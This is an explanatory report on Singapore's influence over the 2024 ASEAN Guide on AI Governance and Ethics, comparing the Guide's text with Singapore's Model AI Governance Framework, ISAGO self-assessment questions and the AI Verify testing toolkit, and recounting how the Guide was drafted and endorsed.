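# Singapore's influence on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, 2023–2024

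## What were Singapore's AI governance tools before the ASEAN Guide?

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics gives companies and governments in Southeast Asia voluntary recommendations for managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed it on 2 February 2024. Singapore led the drafting and, by February 2024, had been publishing its own AI governance tools for five years. This raises the question of how much Singapore shaped a document that ten governments endorsed.

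ASEAN's members at the time were Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. They decide by consultation and consensus, so one unwilling government can hold up a text. ASEAN also cannot legislate, so what its ministers agree on becomes law in a member state only if that state enacts it. The ten countries differ widely in digital capacity too. Singapore had an established data protection regulator and a large technology sector, while Cambodia still had no general data protection law. Under these conditions, a voluntary guide is about as much as ASEAN can produce quickly. A government that brings a finished text to the discussions has an advantage, and Singapore brought several.

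### The Model AI Governance Framework

The oldest of these tools is the Model AI Governance Framework (Model Framework), which the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator, adapted from its own discussion paper of June 2018. PDPC's *Model AI Framework First Edition* (2019) gives the framework's purpose as greater certainty for industry and wider adoption of AI, "while ensuring that regulatory imperatives are met". Singapore released the first edition on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, and the second at the following year's meeting, on 21 January 2020. The ASEAN Guide cites the second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). Singapore's data protection act designates the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which later led the ASEAN drafting, as the commission, so PDPC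 and IMDA are legally the same body.

PDPC wrote the Model Framework for organisations of any size and sector that deploy AI at scale. It excluded firms that merely install an update to off-the-shelf software that happens to contain AI. PDPC collected existing ethical principles in an annex and turned some of them into business practices. It left legal liability, intellectual property and the effects of AI on employment for separate study. Adoption is voluntary and does not exempt companies from existing law.

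Two principles guide the practical advice. The first is that organisations using AI in decision-making should ensure that the process is explainable, transparent and fair. The second is that AI solutions should be "human-centric", by which PDPC means putting people's well-being and safety first in design, development and deployment. PDPC acknowledges that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are unattainable and asks organisations to get as close as they can.

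The advice itself covers four areas:

- Internal governance structures and measures: a company gives particular staff or departments responsibility for its AI systems, trains them and adds AI to its existing risk controls. Mastercard, one of PDPC's examples, scores each proposed AI project for risk and sends only the high-risk ones to a council of executives, data scientists and business staff.
- The level of human involvement in decisions that AI makes or supports.
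- Operations management: a company traces where its data came from, checks the data for errors and bias, and keeps separate datasets for training, testing and validation. It also explains how its model reaches results. PDPC suggests plain counterfactuals: a lender might tell a rejected applicant that an average debt 15% smaller would have secured the loan. Where nobody can explain a model, the company can at least document that the same situation produces the same result.
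- Stakeholder interaction and communication: a company tells customers that it uses AI, explains decisions that affect them and gives them a channel for feedback and for contesting decisions.

The PDPC expects companies to choose among these measures. It treats explainability, robustness (the ability to cope with faulty or unexpected input) and regular retuning as close to essential. It suggests audits, full decision records and replication by an independent team, which cost more, only for the features where they matter most.

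### Choosing the level of human involvement

For the second area, PDPC offers a method that starts with three possible arrangements. With a human-in-the-loop, the AI only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person acts. For example, a doctor may use the system to suggest diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition, but the doctor decides. With a human-over-the-loop, a person supervises the system and can take control when something goes wrong. PDPC compares this to a driver changing a satellite navigation route mid-trip. With a human-out-of-the-loop, the system acts alone and nobody can override it, as when an online shop generates product suggestions.

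To choose how much to involve humans in an AI system's decisions, a company first sets its commercial goals for the AI. It then rates the probability and severity of harm to the individual or organisation concerned as high or low, which places the system in one of four quadrants. PDPC gives the example of an online retailer that wants to recommend food products based on browsing and past purchases. The retailer defines harm as a recommendation that misses what the customer wants. Severity is low because the customer still decides whether to buy, while probability depends on how well the system works. Because severity is low, no human needs to be in the loop whether probability is high or low, though the retailer should revisit the assessment regularly.

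PDPC does not set a numerical scale for either axis or a fixed answer for each quadrant. It also lets the company define harm. If the retailer had counted damage to customers' health from a poor diet, it might have rated severity higher and reached a different answer. A footnote adds other considerations, including whether the harm is reversible and whether human review is feasible.

Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It kept humans out of the loop and monitored the model's performance instead, largely because it reasoned that staff could not review so many decisions, but also because a poor match seldom endangers anyone. PDPC is firmer about safety-critical systems and advises that a person should be able to take control or, if that isn't possible, that the system should be able to shut down safely.

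### ISAGO and the Compendium of Use Cases

Singapore issued two companions to the second edition of the Model Framework. The first, the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), turns the framework into questions for a company to ask itself. Its text is the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). The Forum co-developed it through its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and more than 60 organisations contributed, including Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and the Singapore bank DBS.

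ISAGO has 64 questions in five groups, one on the reasons for deploying AI and one for each area of the Model Framework. Half of the questions concern operations management. Some are narrow, such as "Is the dataset used up-to-date?" and "Is the feedback channel managed by appropriate personnel?" Others are broad, such as "Did your organization ensure that AI model deployed is sufficiently robust?" ISAGO lists practices to consider beside the questions. Those for robustness include adversarial testing, in which testers feed the model deliberately difficult input, and a back-up procedure in case the model fails.

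A company using ISAGO goes through its list of questions, notes where its practice falls short of the Model Framework and chooses remedies that suit it. Some questions are labelled "Relevant only in limited scenarios", and the introduction warns companies against trying to implement everything. ISAGO has no scoring system, and a company does not have to show its answers to anyone.

The second companion is the Compendium of Use Cases, which appeared in two volumes in 2020. PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) describes it as showing how local and international organisations had applied the Model Framework. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, said its aim was to "showcase successful implementation". The cases are therefore good evidence that a willing company can follow the advice, but not of how many companies do. The government's January 2020 press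 release, available as CUJO AI's *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), said that fifteen global companies had adopted the Model Framework.

### AI Verify

Self-assessment rests on the company's word. With AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, IMDA and PDPC tried to add measurement. They launched it in Davos on 25 May 2022 as a "minimum viable product", an early version with just enough features for users to try. Ten organisations or partnerships, among them Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google and Singapore Airlines, had already tested it or commented on it, according to MCI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). (MCI, the Ministry of Communications and Information, is MDDI's former name.)

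AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that a company first chooses the report it wants, then gives the toolkit only the inputs that report needs. For the technical tests, the company supplies its trained model as a file, test data, and settings such as the personal attribute to examine for bias. For the process checks, it works through 85 criteria and records whether it has documents proving that it meets each one. The software runs on the company's own systems, so the model and data stay in-house.

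By June 2023 the framework covered eleven principles, up from the eight in OECD's *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a government account of the pilot. Three of the eleven get technical tests:

- Explainability: the software estimates how much each input, such as income or age, contributes to the model's predictions.
- Robustness: the software alters the test data and measures how far the model's accuracy falls.
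- Fairness: the software compares the model's errors across groups, for instance men and women.

The toolkit uses process checks for all eleven principles. Eight have only these checks: transparency, repeatability and reproducibility, safety, security, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. To meet the safety principle, for example, a company shows records of its risk assessments. IMDA built the technical tests for the other three on existing software. *AI Verify*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the widely used open-source testing libraries that the toolkit packages together.

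The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows what the output looks like for a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The summary page records that all three technical tests "ran successfully", which means only that the software completed them, and that the company answered "yes" to 32 process checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The report gives no overall grade. Several pages later, it shows that the model's accuracy drops from 50% to 26% on altered data and recommends looking for ways to make the model more robust.

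The company's own choices also shape the result. In the sample, the user picked gender as the sensitive attribute, and the two groups differed by 0.04 or less on the chosen measures. The model also used race as an input, but the fairness test did not cover it because the user had not selected it. A company could therefore produce an accurate and reassuring report by testing for a bias that its model does not have.

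In 2023 the toolkit could test only supervised learning models, which learn from labelled examples. It worked on models that sort cases into two or more classes or predict a number, with most tabular or image data. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that it could not test generative AI, a category that includes ChatGPT, which was then half a year old. The testing framework did not cover generative AI until it was updated on 29 May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

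AI Verify also did not set a pass mark. The primer uses the phrase "no pass or fail", and MCI warned at the launch that a tested system might still carry risks or biases. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA left out thresholds because AI and the methods for testing it were changing quickly, and IMDA planned to add some for particular contexts as more companies used the toolkit.

During the pilot, only registered participants could obtain the software. On 7 June 2023, IMDA made it open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary, to develop it with outside contributors. IMDA's announcement, available as Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), lists seven premier members that set the foundation's direction. They are IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the Singapore state investor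 Temasek. More than 50 general members also joined. IMDA argued that AI testing was still young and needed expertise from industry and research. The drawback is that companies that sell AI help decide how a government-backed test of AI develops.

### Why Singapore preferred voluntary tools

While IMDA was opening up AI Verify, the European Union was completing its AI Act, a binding law for AI across all sectors. Explaining why Singapore was not doing the same, MCI (2023) told Parliament on 6 July that AI was spreading into so many sectors and uses that "we cannot adopt a one-size-fits-all approach to regulate it", and that the government could not foresee every risk.

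In the June announcement that Microsoft posted, IMDA had also argued that regulation works only once the tests and technical standards behind it exist, and that most of these were still under development. Until then, it said, governments could use and update existing laws, such as data protection and sectoral legislation. IMDA warned that strict rules could slow innovation, for example by hindering collaboration on open-source models. Singapore did not "currently intend" to pass a general AI law, but IMDA described its tools as groundwork for effective regulation later.

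*While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience* (Goh, 2023) reported that Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong admitted his government, like most, knew no more about AI than people in the technology industry. He thought it needed experience with AI to regulate it well. In May 2024, after the ASEAN Guide had been endorsed, *Singapore's three-pronged approach to AI governance doesn't include an overarching AI law* (Damazo-Santos, 2024) reported that the government still saw no need for such a law.

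The argument about sequence is convincing for technical tests, because AI Verify had no thresholds and a law requiring companies to pass it would have had nothing to enforce. The argument is less convincing for simpler duties, such as telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot. A law requiring companies to do so would need no new testing science, and PDPC had recommended this disclosure in 2020.

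Economic strategy probably mattered as well. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the government saw AI as a key to growth and did not want to stifle investment. It adds that a country of Singapore's size is more likely to be a "price-taker" than a "price-setter" in global AI rules. Still, in the 2020 press release that CUJO AI posted, the government said it believed its approach could "serve as a common global reference point". Voluntary guidance suits that ambition because another country can adopt it without changing any law. In the same July 2023 reply, MCI told Parliament that Singapore would soon chair the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) and wanted to develop an ASEAN guide on AI governance and ethics with the other members.

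## Who drafted the ASEAN Guide, and how was it agreed?

ASEAN raised the idea of a guide in January 2021, and its digital ministers backed it in February 2023. When MCI told Parliament about the planned guide in July 2023, Singapore was already leading the drafting.

### The mandate in the Digital Masterplan

The mandate for the ASEAN Guide comes from the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, a five-year programme for the region's telecommunications and digital economy. ASEAN adopted the plan on 22 January 2021 at the first ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN), held by videoconference (ASEAN, 2021). The plan lists 37 "enabling actions" (ASEAN, 2021). Action 2.7 is to provide regional guidance on how to govern AI ethically and on which radio frequencies and technology to use for the Internet of Things (IoT), the everyday devices and sensors that connect to a network.

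The Masterplan's description of Enabling Action 2.7 suggests a regional guide to the governance and ethical issues that arise when organisations deploy AI, although Trajano (2025) later wrote that the Masterplan never mentions AI. The passage is easy to miss because it sits in the chapter on broadband and is mostly about an airport that wants to install connected devices, has to choose among half a dozen wireless technologies, and may pick one that soon becomes obsolete. The follow-up steps deal only with connected devices, as do the measures of success, which include revenue from IoT connectivity.

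ASEAN rated the action as medium importance. The Masterplan's timetable covers only high-importance actions, and the ASEAN Secretariat and "commissioning" member states decide when to carry out the rest. ASEAN had therefore approved the idea of an AI guide without setting a deadline or naming an author, so some government had to take it up.

Singapore may also have helped shape the mandate. The Masterplan introduces the idea by calling for a trusted ecosystem in which businesses benefit from innovation and consumers are confident to use AI. Singapore has described its own approach to AI governance in almost the same words. This similarity suggests Singapore's involvement but does not prove that Singapore wrote the passage.

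### From the ministers' agreement to a confidential draft

The ministers took up the project at their third meeting, on the Philippine island of Boracay on 9 and 10 February 2023. In their joint statement (ASEAN, 2023), they noted that a study of the region's AI landscape was complete and welcomed the development of a guide that year. The statement does not name a country to write it. Singapore, the vice-chair at Boracay, was to host the next meeting in early 2024, which gave it a reason to want the guide finished by then.

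*Southeast Asia to set ‘guardrails’ on AI with new governance code*, a June 2023 Reuters article by Potkin and Wongcha-um, gave the first public account of the drafting. The reporters spoke to five officials with direct knowledge of the work, and three sources said Singapore was leading the talks. One official thought the drafting could finish towards the end of the year. The officials would not describe the contents because the discussions were at an early stage and ASEAN's process was confidential. Singapore's ministry described its role more modestly, saying that as the 2024 chair it would collaborate with the other members to develop the guide.

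Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*, published on 11 October 2023, described a draft of the guide. The draft advised companies to set up a structure for assessing AI risks and to train staff in AI governance, but left the specifics to companies and local regulators. It also advised companies to take cultural differences between countries into account. It warned of misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and left each government to decide how to respond. It did not define any category of AI use as unacceptable.

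Three sources told Reuters that the draft was circulating among technology companies for feedback. Meta, IBM and Google had received it. IBM and Google were already premier members of IMDA's AI Verify Foundation. Stephen Braim, IBM's vice-president for government affairs in Asia, was pleased that the guide aligned closely with other leading frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST. Meta and Google did not respond to Reuters.

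Technology executives also told Reuters that a hands-off approach would limit the compliance burden in a region where local laws were already complex. Their approval is unsurprising, since companies can ignore a voluntary guide without penalty. It is evidence that the draft suited them, but it does not show that they changed it. It is not known what feedback the companies gave or whether the drafters accepted any of it.

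### The EU's case for stricter rules

The European Union had hoped Southeast Asia would go further. Earlier in 2023, EU officials toured Asian countries to persuade governments to follow its lead by adopting rules for technology firms, including duties to disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content. Their model was the AI Act, then under negotiation, which sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and places legal duties on the companies behind high-risk systems.

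The EU had reason to think that others might follow its lead, because its data protection law had become a template for other large economies. But senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that they were optimistic about what AI could do for the region and that the EU was pushing for regulation before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. "We still want innovation," one of them said. IMDA had made much the same argument when it launched the AI Verify Foundation. Reuters did not name the three countries, but even if Singapore was one of them, senior officials in at least two other ASEAN governments shared this view.

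Common rules on what AI systems may generate would also have had to fit national laws that differ widely on censorship, misinformation and hate speech. Thailand, for example, has laws against criticising its monarchy.

Reuters presented the draft as a setback for the EU. A European Commission spokesperson replied that the EU wanted "similar principles" and was "not seeking full harmonisation". Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, thought the two sides were close enough to agree on basic principles of human rights. The Commission may have been lowering its ambitions after a disappointing tour, but it had some success by this narrower standard. The Guide (ASEAN, 2024) records that its drafters referred to the EU's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics. The EU guidelines, like the Guide, are voluntary, so ASEAN borrowed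 from the EU's earlier, softer approach but declined to copy the law that followed.

EU law could still affect the region without ASEAN's agreement. In *ASEAN's New Dilemma*, an analysis for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, Fong (2023) warned that the EU's AI Act might affect Southeast Asian companies through their dealings with European firms, as its data protection law had.

### Endorsement in Singapore

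Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chaired the fourth ADGMIN in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024, with Thailand as vice-chair. MDDI's *Singapore chairs 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2024) lists two priorities that Singapore would press as chair, with AI governance first and scams and cybersecurity second.

The ministers probably had little left to negotiate when they met on 1 February 2024. The file name of the published Guide ends in "201223_v2", which looks like a date of 20 December 2023, six weeks earlier. Senior officials from the member states met on 30 and 31 January, and the ministers' joint statement is dated 31 January (with the year misprinted as 2023), the day before the ministers' own meeting.

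In that statement, ASEAN (2024) endorsed the Guide and welcomed a recommendation to set up a working group on AI governance, which became the WG-AI. The wording shows Singapore's influence on at least the presentation. In June 2023, Singapore's ministry had told Reuters that the guide would be a "practical and implementable step to support the trusted deployment" of AI. Eight months later, the ministers used the same phrase, with "tool" in place of "step". They also approved a 2024 programme of digital cooperation with the EU that listed AI governance as a priority.

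In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting*, Teo (2024) said that Singapore had "collaborated with fellow Member States" on the Guide, and thanked each of them for their support and contributions. She called the Guide a signal to the world's AI developers and policy-makers to keep ASEAN's needs in mind, and argued that common guidelines would make those needs easier to meet. A large foreign company will find it harder to overlook ten governments with one set of expectations than ten with separate ones, even if none of those expectations is binding.

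On the same day as the endorsement, the EU approved the technical details of the AI Act, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The council, which represents American companies in the region, called ASEAN's approach "pragmatic as opposed to fear-based".

### Who wrote it, and who was consulted?

There are two accounts of who made the Guide. IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, a web page last updated in September 2025, states that IMDA led its development. Teo spoke of collaboration. So did Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, who described a process that sought the views of all member states, ASEAN's dialogue partners and industry. (Dialogue partners are outside powers with formal ties to ASEAN, such as China, Japan, the United States and the EU.)

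IMDA has reason to claim credit for a document that other countries now use, and a minister chairing a meeting of equals has reason to share that credit. But outside evidence supports IMDA's claim, since three sources told Reuters during the drafting that Singapore was leading it. IMDA also doesn't claim to have worked alone, and describes extensive consultations with the same three groups that Fong lists.

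The accounts are compatible if drafting a text is separate from consenting to it. One government can prepare the draft, collect comments and revise it, while all ten can still reject the result. Under ASEAN's consensus rule, Singapore could not have pushed through a passage that another member firmly opposed. But it could decide what text the others responded to. Passages stayed in unless someone challenged them, and a member that disliked one had to object and propose something better.

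This arrangement favours experienced countries, and the members' experience varied widely. When Fong surveyed the region in August 2023, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had no national AI strategy. Singapore had one, as well as a seat in an OECD expert group on AI. Some governments could send officials who had spent years on AI governance, while others probably had few people to spare for a detailed review. The "contributions" Teo described from each member state could be anything from rewritten sections to a note of approval.

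The drafts and the other members' written comments would show how much those members changed, but ASEAN kept both confidential during the drafting and does not appear to have published them since. It is also unclear which dialogue partners commented or what they wanted. This matters particularly for the EU, which was entitled to comment as a dialogue partner while it was also campaigning for stricter rules. The October report allows only a rough comparison with the final text, which kept the warnings about deepfakes and the proposed working group and remained voluntary.

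Neither IMDA nor Fong names any civil society group among those consulted on the Guide. *Can AI Be Good?* (2024), from the trade publication CDOTrends, mentions policymakers, companies and technical experts. Consumer, labour or human rights organisations may still have seen a draft. However, IMDA lists "academia and civil society" among the partners of the later WG-AI, but does not use that term for those consulted on the Guide. Its examples of such partners are UNESCO, a United Nations agency, and the ASEAN Foundation, which ASEAN created. Companies that sell AI saw the text before it was final, but there is no sign that organisations representing people affected by AI did.

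### Would ASEAN have chosen voluntary rules anyway?

Singapore preferred voluntary tools at home and led the drafting of the Guide, which is also voluntary. This doesn't show that Singapore made it voluntary, because the Masterplan had called for "guidance" in 2021 and the ministers were already calling the document a guide in February 2023.

Observers also expected the guide to be non-binding. In August 2023, two months before Reuters reported on the draft, Fong predicted that any regional AI policy would consist of best practices, mainly because ASEAN has no legislature. She also found that six members had national AI strategies (Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam), none of them legally binding. After the endorsement, she wrote that a more ambitious text "would miss the mark" because members differ so much in digital capability and capacity to regulate.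 The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a think tank, also thought the hands-off approach was to be expected in such a diverse region, but added that ASEAN could adopt binding rules later.

ASEAN has no legislature, but its governments can bind themselves by treaty, as they have on electronic commerce. In 2023 they also opened negotiations on a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, allowing until the end of 2025 to conclude them. The Guide, by contrast, took about a year from the Boracay meeting. A treaty on AI would have been possible, but not by February 2024.

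Some members were also interested in firmer rules. Fong noted that Thailand was trying to introduce mandatory AI standards, and the US-ASEAN Business Council reported that the Philippines was interested in proposing a regional regulatory framework when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. The ministers' own statements reflect this difference slightly. At Boracay, under a Philippine chair, they recognised a need for "policies and regulations" on emerging technologies. A year later in Singapore, they referred instead to "policies and guidance". The new wording may only reflect a change of drafter, though the drafting had passed from a government open to regional regulation to one that preferred to wait.

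The Guide would therefore very likely have been voluntary whichever country led the work. Singapore's leadership probably had more effect on the Guide's timing and content. ASEAN had set no deadline for the action, so it could have stayed on the list for years without a government willing to do the writing. A different lead country could also have written a voluntary guide that named AI uses companies should avoid altogether, or presented the document as a first step towards regional law.

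## Which parts of the ASEAN Guide come from Singapore?

ASEAN kept the drafts confidential, but anyone can compare the published Guide with earlier Singapore documents. The central chapter, on how companies should govern their AI, follows the second edition of the Model Framework closely and sometimes word for word. The principles, the definitions and some of the detailed advice draw on other sources.

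| Part of the text | Model Framework or ISAGO | ASEAN Guide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of guidance | Four | The same four, with almost identical descriptions | Kept |
| Levels of human involvement | Three | The same three, plus a warning about careless approval | Kept |
| Probability and severity grid | Four quadrants | The same quadrants, plus three risk tiers | Kept, with an addition |
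| Guiding principles | Two | Seven | Changed |
| Stages of an AI project | Three | Five | Changed |
| Types of bias in data | Two | Six | Changed |
| Self-assessment | 64 questions | 39 questions, with space for answers | Shortened |
| Effects on jobs | Left for separate study | Advice on redesigning jobs | Added |
| Energy use | No advice | Advice to estimate and limit it | Added |
| Advice to governments | None | National and regional recommendations | Added |
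| Generative AI | No advice | Six risks and proposals for further work | Added |

### The four areas of guidance

The ASEAN Guide uses the same four headings as PDPC's document, in the same order, and the short descriptions beneath them differ only in punctuation. Both documents also contain the same grammatical mistake, offering a method "to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite". Two drafters working independently would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same sentence, though they might choose similar headings.

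The ASEAN Guide also takes many smaller details from Singapore. It repeats the example of a loan applicant who would have succeeded with 15% less debt, and the warning that a stock-picking system could make markets more volatile if many investors follow it. PDPC listed six factors for deciding whether to let customers opt out of an AI service, and the Guide lists all of them except the cost of the alternatives.

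Most of the changes add detail. On internal governance, ASEAN includes a three-level escalation model from GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators. Under this model, riskier systems go to a body with more authority. ASEAN also acknowledges that a central ethics board may be too much for a small company. In operations management, it replaces PDPC's three-stage process with a five-stage life cycle. The cycle starts before a company collects any data, with the question of whether AI would solve the problem.

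Some of ASEAN's additions to the Model Framework also come from Singapore. PDPC left AI's effects on employment out of the Model Framework, but ASEAN asks companies to assess those effects and redesign jobs so that AI supports workers. It refers companies to another PDPC publication, *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI*, for guidance on how to do this.

The ASEAN Guide tells companies to consider local norms because some products or topics may be unacceptable in one country but not in another. PDPC made the same point in 2020, using gaming advertisements as its example. The Guide also asks companies to allow for countries' different levels of digital maturity and to train systems on enough data in the relevant languages. Neither of these points appears in the Model Framework, and both matter more across ten countries than in Singapore alone. Other members may well have asked for them,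 though the published text does not identify who proposed each point.

### Human involvement and the risk grid

The ASEAN Guide keeps PDPC's three levels of human involvement, along with the examples of the doctor and the online shop. For human-over-the-loop, it changes the example from a driver who alters a navigation route to one who supervises a partly self-driving car.

ASEAN also warns that people who review a usually accurate system may get used to clicking "approve" and miss its occasional errors. This addition is useful because human review protects people only if the reviewers keep checking the system's output.

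The ASEAN Guide uses the same grid of probability and severity as PDPC. It moves PDPC's footnote on reversibility and the feasibility of human review into the main text, and adds the number of people the system could affect as a factor. It also adds three risk tiers (minimal, medium and high), which PDPC did not have.

However, the ASEAN Guide gives two different tests on the same page for which systems need the most human control. In one passage, it describes high-risk systems as those with high severity "and/or high probability of harm" and recommends tight human control. In another, it recommends a human-in-the-loop for systems where severity and probability are both high.

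One of the Guide's case studies, a hospital bill predictor made by the Singapore start-up UCARE.AI, illustrates the difference. The risk ratings here are only examples and do not come from ASEAN or the company. The system estimates a patient's bill before admission to any of four Singapore hospitals run by Parkway, with a stated accuracy of 82%. ASEAN does not explain how close an estimate must be to count as accurate. Taken at face value, the figure means about 18 in 100 estimates are wrong, so the probability of harm is high.

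The severity of harm is low for most patients, since a wrong estimate may upset their budget but does not change their treatment. Parkway also introduced a price guarantee for six procedures, and for those the hospital would presumably pay for an error instead of the patient.

The two passages then lead to different answers:

- Under the "and/or" wording, high probability alone makes the predictor high-risk. The hospital should control it tightly, for instance by having staff check every estimate before the patient sees it.
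- Under the wording that requires both, low severity means that the predictor does not need a human-in-the-loop. It would fit the medium tier, where ASEAN accepts supervision as an alternative to full control.

The risk tiers make more sense if high risk requires both high severity and high probability. If either is enough, three of the four quadrants are high-risk and the fourth is minimal, so none is left for medium risk. The "either" wording may be a drafting error, or some members may have wanted more caution. Under the published text, a company with a frequent but mild problem can justify the controls for either medium or high risk.

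PDPC's framework does not have this conflict because it never attached risk tiers to the quadrants. In its food retailer example, low severity alone justified leaving humans out of the loop. ASEAN's "and/or" wording therefore departs from Singapore's approach, whether or not the change was deliberate.

### How much of Annex A comes from ISAGO?

Annex A is a template for assessing the risks of an AI system. ASEAN says it adapted the template from ISAGO, which the World Economic Forum published with IMDA. The template has 39 questions, down from 64 in ISAGO, and all but one are recognisably based on ISAGO questions. The exception is a question about whether the system fits the company's strategic priorities.

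Some matching questions show how light the editing was:

| Subject | ISAGO | Annex A |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership (ISAGO 2.3, Annex A 2.2) | Do the board or senior managers "sponsor, support and participate in" AI governance? | Do they "support and participate in" it? |
| Data format (ISAGO 4.10, Annex A 4.8) | "Is the dataset used well-structured and in a machine-understandable form?" | The same question without the word "a" |
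| Explanation (ISAGO 4.24, Annex A 4.17) | Can the company explain how its "AI model" reaches a prediction? | Can the company explain how its "AI system" does so? |
| Replication (ISAGO 4.31, Annex A 4.22) | Did an independent team try to reproduce the results? | Will an independent team try to do so? |
| Opting out (ISAGO 5.13, Annex A 5.3) | Did the company offer an opt-out by default or only on request? | Will users get an opt-out by default or only on request? |

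ASEAN changed "did" to "will" in some questions, which suits an assessment that companies do before launch. It also added a column for responses, which turns ISAGO's checklist into a form, and addressed the template to developers as well as deployers.

Other edits affect the substance. ISAGO marked the question about independent replication as relevant "only in limited scenarios", and Annex A omits this label. Companies can still skip questions that do not apply to them, but the template no longer includes a warning that this check is expensive and seldom necessary.

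The section on communication shrank the most, from 16 questions to four. ISAGO asked whether people could request a review of important AI decisions that affected them. The template in Annex A has no such question, although ASEAN still recommends review channels in the main text. A company that used only the template could complete it without considering how customers might challenge a decision.

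Annex A's instruction to companies to comply with data protection laws "such as PDPA" is also a clear sign that the template came from Singapore. In ISAGO, that abbreviation means Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act. Malaysia and Thailand have laws of the same name, as the Guide mentions elsewhere, but the template does not specify which one. The note attached to the abbreviation cites IMDA's data-sharing framework instead of any of the three laws.

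### The seven principles

The principles owe more to international work. ASEAN lists seven:

1. Transparency and explainability: companies disclose when they use AI and explain its decisions.
2. Fairness and equity: deployers test their systems for bias and correct what they find.
3. Security and safety: systems resist attacks, and people can step in to prevent harm.
4. Human-centricity: AI benefits people and does not manipulate them.
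5. Privacy and data governance: companies protect personal data and control who can use it.
6. Accountability and integrity: deployers answer for their systems' decisions and correct errors.
7. Robustness and reliability: systems cope with faulty input and give consistent results.

The Model Framework had only two guiding principles. The ASEAN Guide has a longer list, for which ASEAN could have drawn on the UNESCO recommendation and the EU ethics guidelines. The Guide's principle of "privacy and data governance" has the same name as one of the EU's seven requirements, and its "transparency and explainability" is also a heading in UNESCO's text.

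The ASEAN Guide also changed the definition of AI. PDPC described AI as technologies that simulate human traits such as reasoning and learning. The ASEAN Guide refers to an "engineered or machine-based system" that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This follows the wording of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had adapted partly from the OECD. The ASEAN Guide also cites NIST for two of the six types of bias it lists, and recommends NIST's playbook alongside ISAGO as a guide to reducing risk.

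Some of the international wording may still have reached ASEAN through Singapore. PDPC had compiled twelve existing principles in an annex, from sources including the OECD, the European Commission and engineering bodies. The annex's entry on fairness includes a warning against algorithmic decisions with "discriminatory or unjust impacts" on different demographic groups, and the ASEAN Guide uses the same phrase. The phrase could have come from PDPC's annex or from one of the annex's sources.

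Singapore and the EU also influenced each other. In the second edition of the Model Framework, Singapore's minister credited feedback from the country's participation in international groups, including the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which wrote the EU ethics guidelines. It is therefore often impossible to call a principle simply Singaporean or European. The four areas and Annex A are much easier to trace because whole sentences match Singapore's texts.

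### AI Verify's place in the Guide

AI Verify appears in three parts of the Guide:

- In the advice on data, ASEAN cites its testing framework as "one example of fairness testing".
- In the advice on explainability, ASEAN lists the toolkit among five tools that help technical staff understand a model. The others are OmniXAI, AIX360, SHAP and LIME.
- In the recommendations to governments, ASEAN suggests promoting tools that help businesses put the Guide into practice, and gives AI Verify as an example of one that covers several principles.

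ASEAN does not require companies to use AI Verify in any of these passages, and Annex A does not mention it. A company could follow every recommendation with other software. The references still gave Singapore's product useful publicity, because ASEAN recommends no other toolkit by name that tests for several principles. ASEAN also presents the AI Verify Foundation as an example of how to involve outside developers in building such tools.

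### Generative AI and the 2023 discussion paper

ASEAN wrote the Guide for traditional AI but included about three pages on generative AI for policymakers. These pages list six risks: human-like mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, intellectual property infringement, loss of privacy, and embedded bias.

ASEAN refers here to *Generative AI*, a discussion paper that IMDA published in June 2023 with Aicadium, an AI company owned by Temasek. The paper proposed ideas to senior leaders in government and business for the trusted adoption of generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) lists the foundation as a third publisher of the discussion paper.

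The discussion paper also listed six risks, including hallucinations (plausible but false output), copyright challenges and embedded biases, according to Security Today's *Singapore seeks expanded governance framework for generative AI*. All three appear in ASEAN's list. For embedded bias, ASEAN cites the discussion paper and describes image generators that show an "African worker" in tattered clothing and a "European worker" as wealthy.

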